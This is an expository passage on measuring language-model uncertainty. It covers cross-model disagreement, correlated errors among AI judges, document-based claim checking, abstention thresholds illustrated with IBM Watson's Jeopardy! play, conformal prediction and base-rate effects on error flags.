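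cross-model disagreement = total − self-disagreement

If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 for different ones, three imaginary cases give:

| Model's answers | Other models' answers | Self-disagreement | Cross-model disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Sydney | 75% Canberra, 25% Sydney | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Half Canberra, half Sydney | Always Canberra | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Always Canberra | 75% Canberra, 25% Sydney | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

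Self-disagreement can't tell the first case from the third, but the total can.

Hamidieh and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each from a different company, on ten tasks: seven sets of questions, school mathematics, translation from German, and news summaries. For a fair comparison, they calculated self-disagreement from ten answers by one model, and the total from two answers by each of the five. On average, the total had a higher AUROC on every task. The gain was 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on questions asked in conversation and 0.13 on translation, but smaller on mathematics and on questions about common misconceptions. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it rose from 0.53 to 0.58, which is still close to chance.

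Checking against other models helped most when the first model's answers agreed with each other. Among the 5% of answers with the least self-disagreement, cross-model disagreement was clearly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. Some earlier methods saved computation by consulting a second model only when the first model's answers varied, so they didn't check errors that the first model repeated.

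The practical benefit was modest. Of the HotpotQA answers left after discarding the most doubtful fifth, 69.2% were right when doubt was measured by the total score and 66.2% when it was measured by self-disagreement. On the questions about misconceptions, the total score did slightly worse, at 73% against 75%. MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, which publicised the work in March 2026, reports that the total score often needs fewer queries. But it requires access to several comparable models and, like semantic entropy, works best when a question has only one right answer.

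### A second model that only reads

The second model doesn't have to write an answer. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had it read the question and the first model's answer in a single pass and calculated how improbable it found the answer's tokens. This is the perplexity measure from the discussion of graders, but with the second model's probabilities. They compared it with other scores, using small open models in pairs where the second was more than five percentage points more accurate. The average AUROCs were:

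| Score | Exam questions | Trivia | School mathematics | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's perplexity | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.62 | One reading |
| Second model's P(True) | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | One reading |
| Whether the second model gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.90 | One answer |
| First model's semantic entropy | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.73 | Ten answers |

On exam questions, reading the answer worked about as well as writing one. On mathematics, it was much worse.

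Some of these results arise because the second model is more accurate. In one mathematics pair, the first model was right 24% of the time and the second 90%, so anyone able to run the second model should use its answer instead. When Qwen2.5-7B checked the almost equally accurate Mistral 7B on trivia questions with a supporting passage, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.42, which is worse than chance, while the uncertainty in Mistral's own token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85. Gorbett and Jana never tested a second model that was less accurate than the first, which is the only kind available to check the best model on the market.

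In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tried to determine whether a second model helps because it knows different things or because it knows more. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better alone than Claude reviewing its own work. The records of Claude's reviews contain no raw output, so nobody can fully verify Claude's results.

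### How often models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Across 71 models on one multiple-choice leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, it was 42%, compared with 13% at random. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

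Checking an answer with a second model works less well when the two models' errors are correlated. Suppose each model answers the same 1,000 four-option questions and gets 800 right. If their errors are independent, the second model is wrong on 40 of the first model's 200 errors and picks the same wrong option on about 13 of those. If their errors are correlated, the second model might be wrong on 100 of the 200 and pick the same wrong option on 60 of those.

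| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors flagged | 187 of 200 | 140 of 200 |
| Right answers flagged | 160 of 800 | 100 of 800 |
| Share of unflagged answers that are wrong | 2% | 8% |

The correlated case is realistic. It uses Kim and colleagues' figure of 60%, and the correlation between the two models' errors is 0.375. That is close to the average of 0.38 that Chen (2026) measured in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* between models from different families on a set of hard exam questions. In this case the check still catches most errors, but it misses more than four times as many as it would if the errors were independent.

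It is less certain how much different models' repeated errors overlap. Tan and colleagues reported a 9.6% overlap for one pair of models, while Ding found that GPT and the two smaller Claude models chose the same wrong answers more often than expected by chance. These findings don't necessarily conflict, because a small overlap can still exceed chance.

### Better models, more similar errors

Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right. To allow for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, calculate

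similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. In the example above, chance agreement is 0.653 and the correlated models agree on 0.76 of the questions, so their similarity is about 0.31. (The full version uses the probabilities the models give to each option.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Similarity rose with accuracy, and harder questions explained little of the increase.

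Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, when one of them chooses the wrong response, a second model chooses it too about 60% of the time.

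Adding more judges of this kind helps little. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the three judges, this gives 1.4, and with the same correlation even a thousand would be worth fewer than 1.8. The errors of leading and small models were nearly uncorrelated, at 0.07, but the small models made many more of them. Six leading models and five small ones were worth 3.8 independent judges, yet their majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone.

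Models' errors correlate even more strongly when they forecast real events. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typically found among people. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because an outcome nobody could foresee makes every forecast wrong in the same direction.

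Chen found that all 67 models in the study failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so no vote among their answers could have been right on those problems. On each of 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model chose the right option, but when Chen removed the options, every model got ten of the questions wrong. Multiple-choice tests may therefore make a panel of models look safer than it is, since in a large panel some model will probably guess right. Disagreement could still have flagged some of the ten questions if the models' wrong answers differed.

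Choosing a second model by its developer is only a rough way to find one that makes different errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) instead compared how 38 models write. A file-compression program can shorten two texts more when they share patterns, so the compressed size of the pair indicates how alike they are. After correcting for chance, the fifth of model pairs whose writing differed most shared errors on other tests about half as often as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the models' texts had almost no predictive value. The correlation between differences in writing and shared errors was fairly weak (a rank correlation of −0.22 after adjusting for accuracy and meaning), but it had the same sign on all ten benchmarks.

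Shared errors also affect a second model that grades answers from its own knowledge. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated less accurate models because they accepted wrong answers that the judges would also have given. In one example from Goel and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

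### Checking claims against documents

A reliable document can correct a mistake that every available model makes. A typical document check works as follows:

1. A model splits the answer into separate claims and replaces words such as "he" with names, so that each claim makes sense alone.
2. For each claim, the system searches the web or a chosen collection and retrieves a few passages.
3. A model reads the claim and the passages, and decides whether they support it, contradict it or do neither.
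4. The system flags the contradicted claims, and possibly also those for which it found no evidence.

The sentence "Sydney, the capital of Australia, hosted the 2000 Olympics" contains a false claim and a true one. Checking each claim separately with a search can flag the false one without flagging the other. A biography with seven claims, about the average in Farquhar and colleagues' experiment, needs seven searches and eight model calls. Their semantic entropy method needed almost 130 extra answers for a biography of that length.

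The third step requires a difficult choice about how to treat claims without evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 claims are false, the search finds a decisive passage for 80% of all claims, and the model reads 95% of those passages correctly.

| Flagged claims | False claims caught | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicted only | 76 of 100 | 36 of 900 |
| Contradicted or without evidence | 96 of 100 | 216 of 900 |

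The stricter rule catches 20 more false claims and flags 180 more true ones.

This example is probably too favourable, because it assumes that the search does equally well on true and false claims. Models tend to make more mistakes about obscure people and places, which also have fewer documents about them. If the search found a decisive passage for only half of the false claims, the first rule would catch about 48 instead of 76. The documents can also be wrong. If the model learned a popular misconception from the same web pages that the search retrieves, the check confirms the error. Restricting the search to a trusted collection reduces this risk but leaves more claims without evidence.

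A model may misread even a good source. It may match a claim to another person with the same name, overlook a "not", or rely on its training instead of the passage. When Gorbett and Jana attached a passage to each trivia question, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 67% to 43%, although three small models answered more questions correctly. The models were answering questions, not checking claims, and the drop may partly reflect how Llama 3 8B formatted its answers.

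Several models can vote on whether a passage supports a claim, but extra models add little if they misread the passage in the same way. Hossain and colleagues trained a program to choose between a simple majority and three more elaborate voting rules. On eight sets of factual claims that people had labelled, it chose the simple majority every time. Checking claims against a document also does little to catch a false conclusion drawn from true claims. To catch that, the steps of the argument must be checked.

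## Setting the threshold for answering, from Watson to current systems

All the signals described so far, from token probabilities to a second model's evaluation, can be turned into a confidence score. Someone then has to choose the score below which the system does not answer.

### The threshold rule

The rule for tests that deduct points also applies to real decisions, with actual harm in place of the deduction. If a right answer gains 1, a wrong one loses c and silence is worth 0, an answer that is right with probability p is worth giving when

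p > c / (1 + c)

With equal stakes the threshold is 50%, and if an error costs nine times what a right answer gains, it is 90%.

The two imaginary systems from the first section show how useful the rule is. Both get 800 of 1,000 questions right. System A assigns a confidence of 0.80 to every answer, while system B assigns 0.95 to 700 answers and 0.45 to the other 300.

| Loss per error | Threshold | System A | System B |
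|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | Answers all, total 700 | Answers all, total 700 |
| 1 | 50% | Answers all, total 600 | Answers 700, total 630 |
| 9 | 90% | Answers none, total 0 | Answers 700, total 350 |
| 25 | 96% | Answers none, total 0 | Answers none, total 0 |

B's better discrimination helps only when errors are moderately harmful. The confidence scores make no difference when errors do little harm, and neither system is good enough to use when errors are very harmful.

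The rule also works only if p is the true probability. If a system reports 0.9 for answers that are right 80% of the time, and the penalty for an error is 9 points, each of those answers loses 1 point on average.

Declining to answer is rarely worth exactly zero. If a right answer gains g, a wrong answer loses c, and declining is worth s, the threshold for answering is (c + s) / (g + c). Suppose g and c are both 1, and each declined question goes to a person, which is worth 0.6 after subtracting the cost of that person's time. The threshold rises from 50% to 80%. If declining does harm, s is negative and the threshold falls.

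### How Watson computed its confidence

IBM's Watson is a useful case because its designers worked out in detail both how confident it should be in an answer and what it stood to gain or lose by giving it. Watson played *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show in which the first contestant to press a buzzer may answer. A right answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score and a wrong one subtracts it. In February 2011, Watson beat the show's two best-known champions, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

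According to *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010), the system searched its stored documents and databases for several hundred candidate answers, and a quick filter kept about 100. More than 50 scoring programs then rated the evidence for each candidate. One might count the words a passage shared with the clue, while another might check whether the dates or places fitted. For a clue about the country that shares Chile's longest land border, simple search scores favoured Bolivia, because news reports often mentioned a border dispute. Geographical evidence and more reliable sources favoured Argentina, the right answer.

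Watson next merged candidates that meant the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combined their scores. A model trained on old clues with known answers had learned how much weight to give each score, and it used those weights to estimate the probability that each candidate was right. IBM's *Watson, 'Jeopardy!' champion* explains more simply that confidence rose as more algorithms independently arrived at the same answer.

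To judge these estimates, Ferrucci and colleagues plotted precision, the share of given answers that were right, against the share of clues answered. They explain the plot with two theoretical systems that would each get 40% right if they answered every clue. The first has perfect confidence scores, so if it answered only the half of the clues it was most confident about, it would get 80% of them right. The second has meaningless scores and would get 40% right however few clues it answered. A system based purely on text search had a nearly flat curve, close to that of the second system. When answering 70% of the clues, Watson reached about 70% precision by the end of 2008 and about 85% by 2010. Jennings had answered 62% of the clues with 92% precision in his record run of 74 wins.

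### Why Watson's threshold was 50%

In *Jeopardy!*, a right answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, so the simple rule sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. According to Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!*, Watson used a threshold near this in the vast majority of situations. Some former contestants who played practice games against it objected strongly that this was too low.

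The calculations suggested that it was slightly too high. A contestant who stays silent leaves the clue to the opponents, so silence has a cost. In simulated games between average human players, a right answer to a $1,000 clue early in the game raised a player's chance of winning by about 3.25 percentage points. Leaving the clue to the others lowered it by about 0.86. A wrong answer cost both amounts, because the others could then try. The threshold is therefore

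3.25 / (2 × 3.25 + 0.86) ≈ 0.44

Tesauro and colleagues still thought that a 50% threshold may have been the prudent choice. Watson was slightly overconfident around that level, so an answer it rated at 50% was right a little less than half the time. Many of its wrong answers in this range also revealed the right answer to its opponents.

In the simulations, the threshold rose from 44% to about 67% after one opponent answered wrongly and to 78% after two did. When the simulation made the players' errors independent, it rose only to about 50% and 53%. Human contestants tend to be wrong about the same clues, so an opponent's error is a reason to doubt one's own answer, even though it rules out a candidate. The same reasoning applies to language models with correlated errors.

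Near the end of a game, the best threshold could take almost any value, depending on the state of the game rather than on what Watson knew. In one practice game, Watson had $28,000 and its opponents $13,500 and $12,800, with one $800 clue left before the final round. The best threshold was zero, because a right answer would guarantee victory and a wrong one would leave Watson no worse off than staying silent. In other positions, where Watson was certain to win if it stayed silent but could lose if it answered wrong, the program kept it from buzzing at any level of confidence.

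### The Toronto error

Watson made its most famous mistake in the Final Jeopardy round of the first of its two televised games. The category was "U.S. Cities", and the clue described a city whose largest airport is named for a World War II hero and whose second largest is named for a World War II battle. Watson answered "What is Toronto?????" The correct answer was Chicago, whose two airports are O'Hare and Midway.

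Final Jeopardy requires every contestant to answer. Markoff (2011), in *Computer Wins on 'Jeopardy!'*, reports that IBM said the five question marks signalled very low confidence. In PBS's *Smartest Machine* (2011), Ferrucci, who led the project, put Watson's confidence at 14% for Toronto and 11% for Chicago. On a regular clue, Watson would not have answered. Ken (2011), in *Is Jeopardy! in Mathematicians?*, an account of a talk by Ferrucci, adds that Omaha came third with 10%.

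Watson wagered only $947 of the $36,681 it had by then, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Watson AI Crushes Humans in Second Round of Jeopardy*. Contestants bet before they see the clue, so the small wager could not reflect Watson's low confidence in Toronto. Ferrucci explained that Watson bet conservatively because it was well ahead with a second game to play, and because the category's difficulty was uncertain.

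Watson gave the category little weight because it had learned from old games that category titles are a poor guide to the type of answer. For example, the answer to one earlier clue under "U.S. Cities" was the Erie Canal, to which Rochester, New York, owed its growth. Watson also found more evidence connecting Toronto's Pearson airport with the war. The second half of the clue had no verb, which made it hard to parse. Several American towns are called Toronto, and the Canadian city has a baseball team in the American League. When IBM reworded the clue to begin "This US city's largest airport", Chicago moved into first place with 32% confidence against Toronto's 28%, which was still too low for Watson to have answered a regular clue.

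Watson's low confidence flagged its absurd answer, Toronto, but mostly reflected how little evidence the system had found for any candidate. The flag did not depend on identifying Toronto as a Canadian city. The three leading candidates all scored between 10% and 14%, so a threshold of 50% would also have blocked the correct answer, Chicago.

Watson's threshold did not stop every such mistake. In the same game, according to IEEE Spectrum, Watson named an artist when the clue called for an art period. This was a regular clue, so Watson's confidence had presumably passed the threshold. Watson had the right answer on its list, but with a low probability.

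Mind Matters' *Why did Watson think Toronto was in the U.S.A.?* quotes Stephen Baker, who wrote a book about the project, as saying that IBM's team considered having Watson admit that it didn't know the answer in Final Jeopardy. They let it guess instead, which avoided no embarrassment for IBM but was the right decision for the game. A blank answer loses the wager just as a wrong one does, so Watson had nothing more to lose in the game by making a guess with a 14% chance of being right.

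### Risk-coverage curves

Researchers now usually turn Watson's plot upside down and call it a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To draw the curve, one sorts the answers by confidence, starts with the most confident and calculates the risk as each further answer joins. For the two imaginary systems, it passes through these points:

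| Coverage | Risk, system A | Risk, system B |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20% | 5% |
| 85% | 20% | about 14% |
| 100% | 20% | 20% |

The curves show that, if 5% errors are acceptable, system B can answer 70% of the questions and system A can't be used. The area under each curve summarises the whole range, and lower is better. It is 0.20 for A and about 0.075 for B. A perfect ranking of the same 800 right and 200 wrong answers would give about 0.02.

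Like AUROC, the curve depends only on the order of the scores. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the area under the curve for trivia answers from Llama-3.1-8B. Platt scaling left the area unchanged at 0.523. HalluMeasure, a detector that checks separate claims, was much worse calibrated but had a lower, and therefore better, area of 0.400.

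### Telling the model the threshold

Watson used a separate program to compare a score with a threshold. A language model can instead receive the threshold in its prompt and answer or abstain without a separate program. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* calls a model behaviourally calibrated if it answers or abstains correctly at every threshold, even if it never states its confidence as a number.

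In the first attempt to train a model this way, the model abstained equally often whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this failure to a step in the training algorithm. The algorithm samples a group of responses to each question. To rate each response, it subtracts the group's average reward from that response's reward, then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

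Suppose half of a group's responses are wrong and the other half abstain. A wrong answer earns −1 at a target of 50% and −9 at a target of 90%, while an abstention earns 0 at both. After the division, the ratings are −1 and +1 at either target, so this group doesn't train the model to be more careful at 90%. Only groups that also contain a right answer preserve some of the difference between targets, and these were rare.

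He and colleagues left out the division, which made the ratings −0.5 and +0.5 for the lower target and −4.5 and +4.5 for the higher one. High targets then dominated the training and made it unstable, so the team gradually shrank the rewards, more for high targets than for low ones. By the end, with a target t, a right answer earned 1 − t and a wrong one lost t, which kept the break-even confidence at t.

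The training partly worked. When the target rose from 10% to 90%, a 4-billion-parameter model abstained on an average of 49% of questions across eight benchmarks, up from 19%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still nine points below the 90% target.

How well a model met its targets depended heavily on the kind of question. A version with 30 billion parameters met every tested target on AIME mathematics problems, although it solved only 27% of them when it had to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, a set of obscure factual questions, its accuracy fell short of the target by an average of 37 percentage points, nearly the same shortfall as for a model trained without any reward for abstaining. It declined many more of these questions than that model did, and so avoided many errors, but most of the answers it gave were wrong. The researchers suggest that errors on such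 questions usually come from missing facts, which gives a model little basis for distinguishing the questions it can answer from those it can't.

The test is also more lenient than the threshold rule. He et al. count a 90% target as met if 90% of the answers given are right. A system could meet that target with 500 answers that are each 99% likely to be right and 500 that are each 81% likely. The threshold rule would withhold the second group because each answer in it is less than 90% likely to be right.

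Training a model to state its confidence, and then applying a threshold, gave risk-coverage curves similar to those of a model given a target in the prompt. The main difference was that the model given a target could abstain on more questions when the target was high, and so reach lower error rates. It also allowed finer adjustment, because the other model stated its confidence only in multiples of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.92 and 0.98 had the same effect. But a stated confidence can serve users with different stakes, while a model that only answers or abstains has to run again for each new target.

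### Thresholds for single claims

A threshold for a whole answer works badly when the answer contains many claims. If ten claims are each 95% likely to be true and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. A 90% threshold would withhold the whole answer, although nearly everything in it is probably right. A threshold for each claim lets the reader keep the claims that pass, and it can vary with the stakes.

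Abbasli and colleagues' 2026 method first has a model split the response into claims of at most 15 words. Each claim then gets the score

α × (share of repeated answers that contain the claim) + (1 − α) × (verification score)

The verification score comes from the model's token probabilities or its stated confidence. Graded examples determine the weight α. The method then uses graded claims to rescale the scores and flags any claim that scores below the threshold.

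The results are mixed. With GPT-4o on trivia, the claim-level method had an ECE of 0.006, against 0.096 for temperature scaling of the whole answer. Abbasli and colleagues present this as a success for decision-making, but temperature scaling was better at finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.765 against 0.623, and it also had a better Brier score. With Llama-3.1-8B, the claim-level method's ECE was worse too, at 0.200 against 0.045. Trivia questions with short answers are also a poor test of a method meant for long answers.

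The method did badly on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. With GPT-4o, its ECE was 0.412, compared with 0.118 for temperature scaling. Abbasli and colleagues attribute this to the model confidently stating falsehoods. That is plausible in general, but it conflicts with their risk-coverage results on this set. The areas under the curve were between 0.001 and 0.007, which is possible only if the grading counted nearly all answers as right. In that case, the high ECE would mean that confidence was too low. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether the model states misconceptions confidently.

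### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee without assuming that the model's probabilities are accurate. Instead of one answer with a score, it returns a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For multiple-choice questions, a common version works like this:

1. Put N graded questions to the model. For each, record a score that is high when the model did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right option.
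2. To guarantee a probability of 1 − α, multiply N + 1 by 1 − α and round up to a whole number k. The threshold is the k-th smallest score.
3. For a new question, keep every option whose own score is no higher than the threshold.

With 99 graded questions and a 90% guarantee, k is 90. If the 90th smallest score is 0.85, the method keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.15. If the model gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.35 and Melbourne 0.05, the set contains Canberra and Sydney. A system can answer when the set has one member and flag the question when it has more.

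The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the old questions and the new one is equally likely. The new question's score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest old score. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, but the sets become too large to be useful. Stricter guarantees need more graded questions. With fewer than 99, a 99% guarantee forces the method to keep every option.

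The 90% applies to all questions together, including those with large sets of answers. If half the questions get a single answer that is right 84% of the time, and the other half get larger sets that contain the right answer 96% of the time, the total is 90%. A user who acts only on the single answers will find that 16% of them are wrong.

The guarantee also does not apply to each topic separately. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) calibrated a conformal method for generated text on two categories together, inventions and landmarks. The standard version met its target on average but not within each category, while a version that adapts its threshold to the prompt came close to the target in both.

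### When new questions differ from old ones

Exchangeability can fail even if the questions stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the precision of the model's stored numbers. Companies often lower that precision to save memory. Eight small models answered difficult multiple-choice questions at a temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit numbers, and the sets were meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time. They did so 90.2% of the time when the graded questions had used the same settings. When the graded questions had used other settings, the average was 63.9%, and the worst case was 50.8%.

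For example, suppose the right option has a probability of 0.20 at temperature 1, and the others have 0.70 and 0.10. A cut-off of 0.15, chosen at temperature 1, keeps the right option in the set. At temperature 0.5, that option's probability falls to about 0.07, so the same cut-off removes it, even though the ranking of the options hasn't changed.

The effect varied too much between models and question sets for a standard adjustment to correct it. In some cases the answer sets contained the right answer more often than intended. One remedy is to calibrate separately for every setting in use and apply the most cautious resulting threshold. This restores the guarantee for all those settings but makes the answer sets larger.

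A change of language is a more familiar kind of shift. *On Calibration of Multilingual Question Answering LLMs* (Yang, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 110 million to 7 billion parameters and found them poorly calibrated in languages other than English. Adding a small number of cheaply translated examples to the training or calibration data helped considerably. These models are small by current standards, and the largest systems may do better. Still, a company that chose its threshold using English questions has no evidence that the threshold will let through equally few errors in Swahili.

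Watson had a similar problem with a new style of question. In 2008, IBM tried it on questions from TREC, a long-running evaluation of search and question-answering systems. Watson got only about 35% right, compared with more than 50% of *Jeopardy!* clues, even though the TREC questions were more simply worded. Accuracy rose above 60% after the team added components for the new question types and retrained the weights on TREC questions. Ferrucci and colleagues don't report calibration for this test, but the weights that ranked the candidate answers also determined Watson's confidence, so a threshold chosen for *Jeopardy!* would probably also have been wrong for TREC questions.

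Since a shift can come from the users, the model or the server, the safest course is to keep grading a random sample of recent answers, including those that passed the threshold. If 95% of these are right, a sample of 400 estimates that figure with a typical error of about one percentage point. A sample of that size is large enough to detect a fall to 90%, but too small to check every language or topic separately.

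### When errors are rare

A threshold that works well on a difficult benchmark can produce mostly false alarms in ordinary use, even if the detector is just as good at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 15% of right answers. If a share r of all answers are wrong, the share of flags that are correct is

0.80r / (0.80r + 0.15(1 − r))

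For 1,000 answers, this gives:

| Answers that are wrong | Errors flagged | Right answers flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 240 | 105 | 70% |
| 10% | 80 | 135 | 37% |
| 1% | 8 | about 149 | 5% |

If a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 15% of right answers, a reviewer finds one error for every 2.7 flags when the error rate is 10%. When the error rate is 1%, the reviewer has to check almost 20 flags to find one error, and may well stop checking carefully. For half the flags to be correct at the 1% error rate, the detector would have to wrongly flag only about 0.8% of right answers while still catching 80% of errors.

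AUROC does not reveal this problem, because it compares right answers with wrong ones regardless of how many there are of each. Calibration does, but only if someone updates it when the error rate changes. A flagged answer is right 63% of the time when 10% of all answers are wrong, but 95% of the time when only 1% are. A score fitted at the 10% error rate would still be 63% at the 1% rate.

The threshold rule then determines whether to withhold a flagged answer. At an error rate of 10%, withholding flagged answers is worthwhile if the harm from an error is more than about 1.7 times the benefit of a right answer. At 1%, the harm has to be almost 19 times the benefit. A wrong drug dose could easily be that harmful, though a bad film recommendation would not be.

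As models improve, systems move towards the bottom row of the table. A detector that relies on repeated sampling may also catch fewer than 80% of the remaining errors, because more of them may be errors that the model repeats from sample to sample.

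## Wrong answers without a plausible reason

It's easy to guess why someone would mistake Sydney for the capital of Australia, since it is the country's largest and best-known city. ChatGPT once named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, an error with no similar explanation. One might expect errors like this, which lack a plausible reason, to be harder to detect.

Whether these errors can be detected depends on who is trying to detect them, and when. Someone may try to predict the error from the question alone, or a person or program may check the answer once it exists. An ordinary reader who isn't looking for mistakes may or may not notice one. The falcon error was very hard to predict, but anyone who knows what a mammal is would notice it.

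### Do errors fall at random?

*AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) argues that AI errors are hard to foresee because they don't follow the human pattern. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong too, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing calculus. Many safeguards rely on these patterns. Casinos, for example, rotate dealers because people make mistakes when they do the same task for too long. According to the essay, a language model's errors are spread much more evenly across topics. The model may be as likely to suggest that cabbages eat goats as to fail a calculus question, and it is equally confident whether it is right or absurdly wrong.

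The essay has no data, but other researchers have tested these claims. If models were equally confident in right and wrong answers, every confidence score would have an AUROC of 0.5. Token probabilities often score much higher, and even stated confidence usually scores somewhat higher. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites research in which larger models showed the same hard-easy effect as people, while smaller models were overconfident on easy and hard tasks alike. Schneier and Sanders's claim is more accurate for what a user sees, because a chat window shows the model's prose and not its probabilities.

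Errors aren't randomly distributed either. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers of up to 100 digits, solved anagrams, named the largest city within a given distance of another, answered science questions and carried out small office tasks such as rearranging a schedule. Each item came in 15 wordings, and the models gave about 4.2 million answers in total. Zhou and colleagues also asked people how hard the items were and used the replies to rate every item's difficulty from 0 to 100. Unscrambling "efe" scored 18, meaning people expected about 18% of others to fail.

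Accuracy fell as this human measure of difficulty rose, and the correlation was strong for every family and task except BLOOM on addition. But the models also failed on questions that people found very easy. No LLaMA model reached 60% accuracy on the easiest items once lucky guesses were discounted. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on items of medium or high difficulty, and science questions were the only ones with a range of easy items on which it made almost no errors.

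These two findings are compatible. Suppose a model's accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest. Difficulty alone then predicts its errors with an AUROC of about 0.77, which is as good as many of the detectors described earlier. But someone who needs 95% accuracy can't get it by asking only easy questions, because the model gets even the easiest ones wrong one time in ten.

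The models rarely declined more often as the questions got harder, so their refusals didn't show which questions were beyond their ability. Models trained to follow instructions gave many more wrong answers than the base models did, and avoided far fewer questions. Much of what Zhou and colleagues counted as avoidance in the base models was text that didn't answer the question, rather than an admission of ignorance, so this difference is less bad than it sounds. None of the models in the study reasoned at length or used tools such as a calculator, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models fail on these tasks.

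Newer studies also find patterns in the errors. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* reports nearly perfect scores overall, with the remaining errors concentrated in questions about conditional probability and about science that is still changing. Different model families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions, which would be unlikely if errors were random.

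Small changes to a request can still affect whether a model gets it right. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compared ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that counts a success only if the model handles all ten similar prompts correctly. On instructions about word count, GPT-5 fell from 96% to 88% and Qwen3-32B from 83% to 40%. If success on each prompt were independent of the others, the figures would have fallen to about 66% and 16%. The failures therefore cluster on particular instructions, but success on one prompt does not guarantee success on a near copy.

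### What people expect from a model's past answers

Most users assume that a model can do things similar to those they have seen it do well, without first rating the difficulty of their question. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied this habit with questions from 79 exam and reasoning tasks. Participants estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no change, so the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would. They collected 18,972 examples in all.

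People revised their expectations in predictable ways, but the models' abilities often didn't follow the same pattern. In one case, Llama 2 70B kept track of the players' positions in a story about a soccer match, then failed on a nearly identical story. In another, it calculated an economic quantity correctly but got a basic sum wrong. Participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

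Unpredictable errors can make a more capable model less useful. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits gives it only arithmetic and sees no errors. The same user, impressed by the second model's multivariable calculus, gives it all three kinds of problem. If there are equal numbers of each, a third of its answers are wrong.

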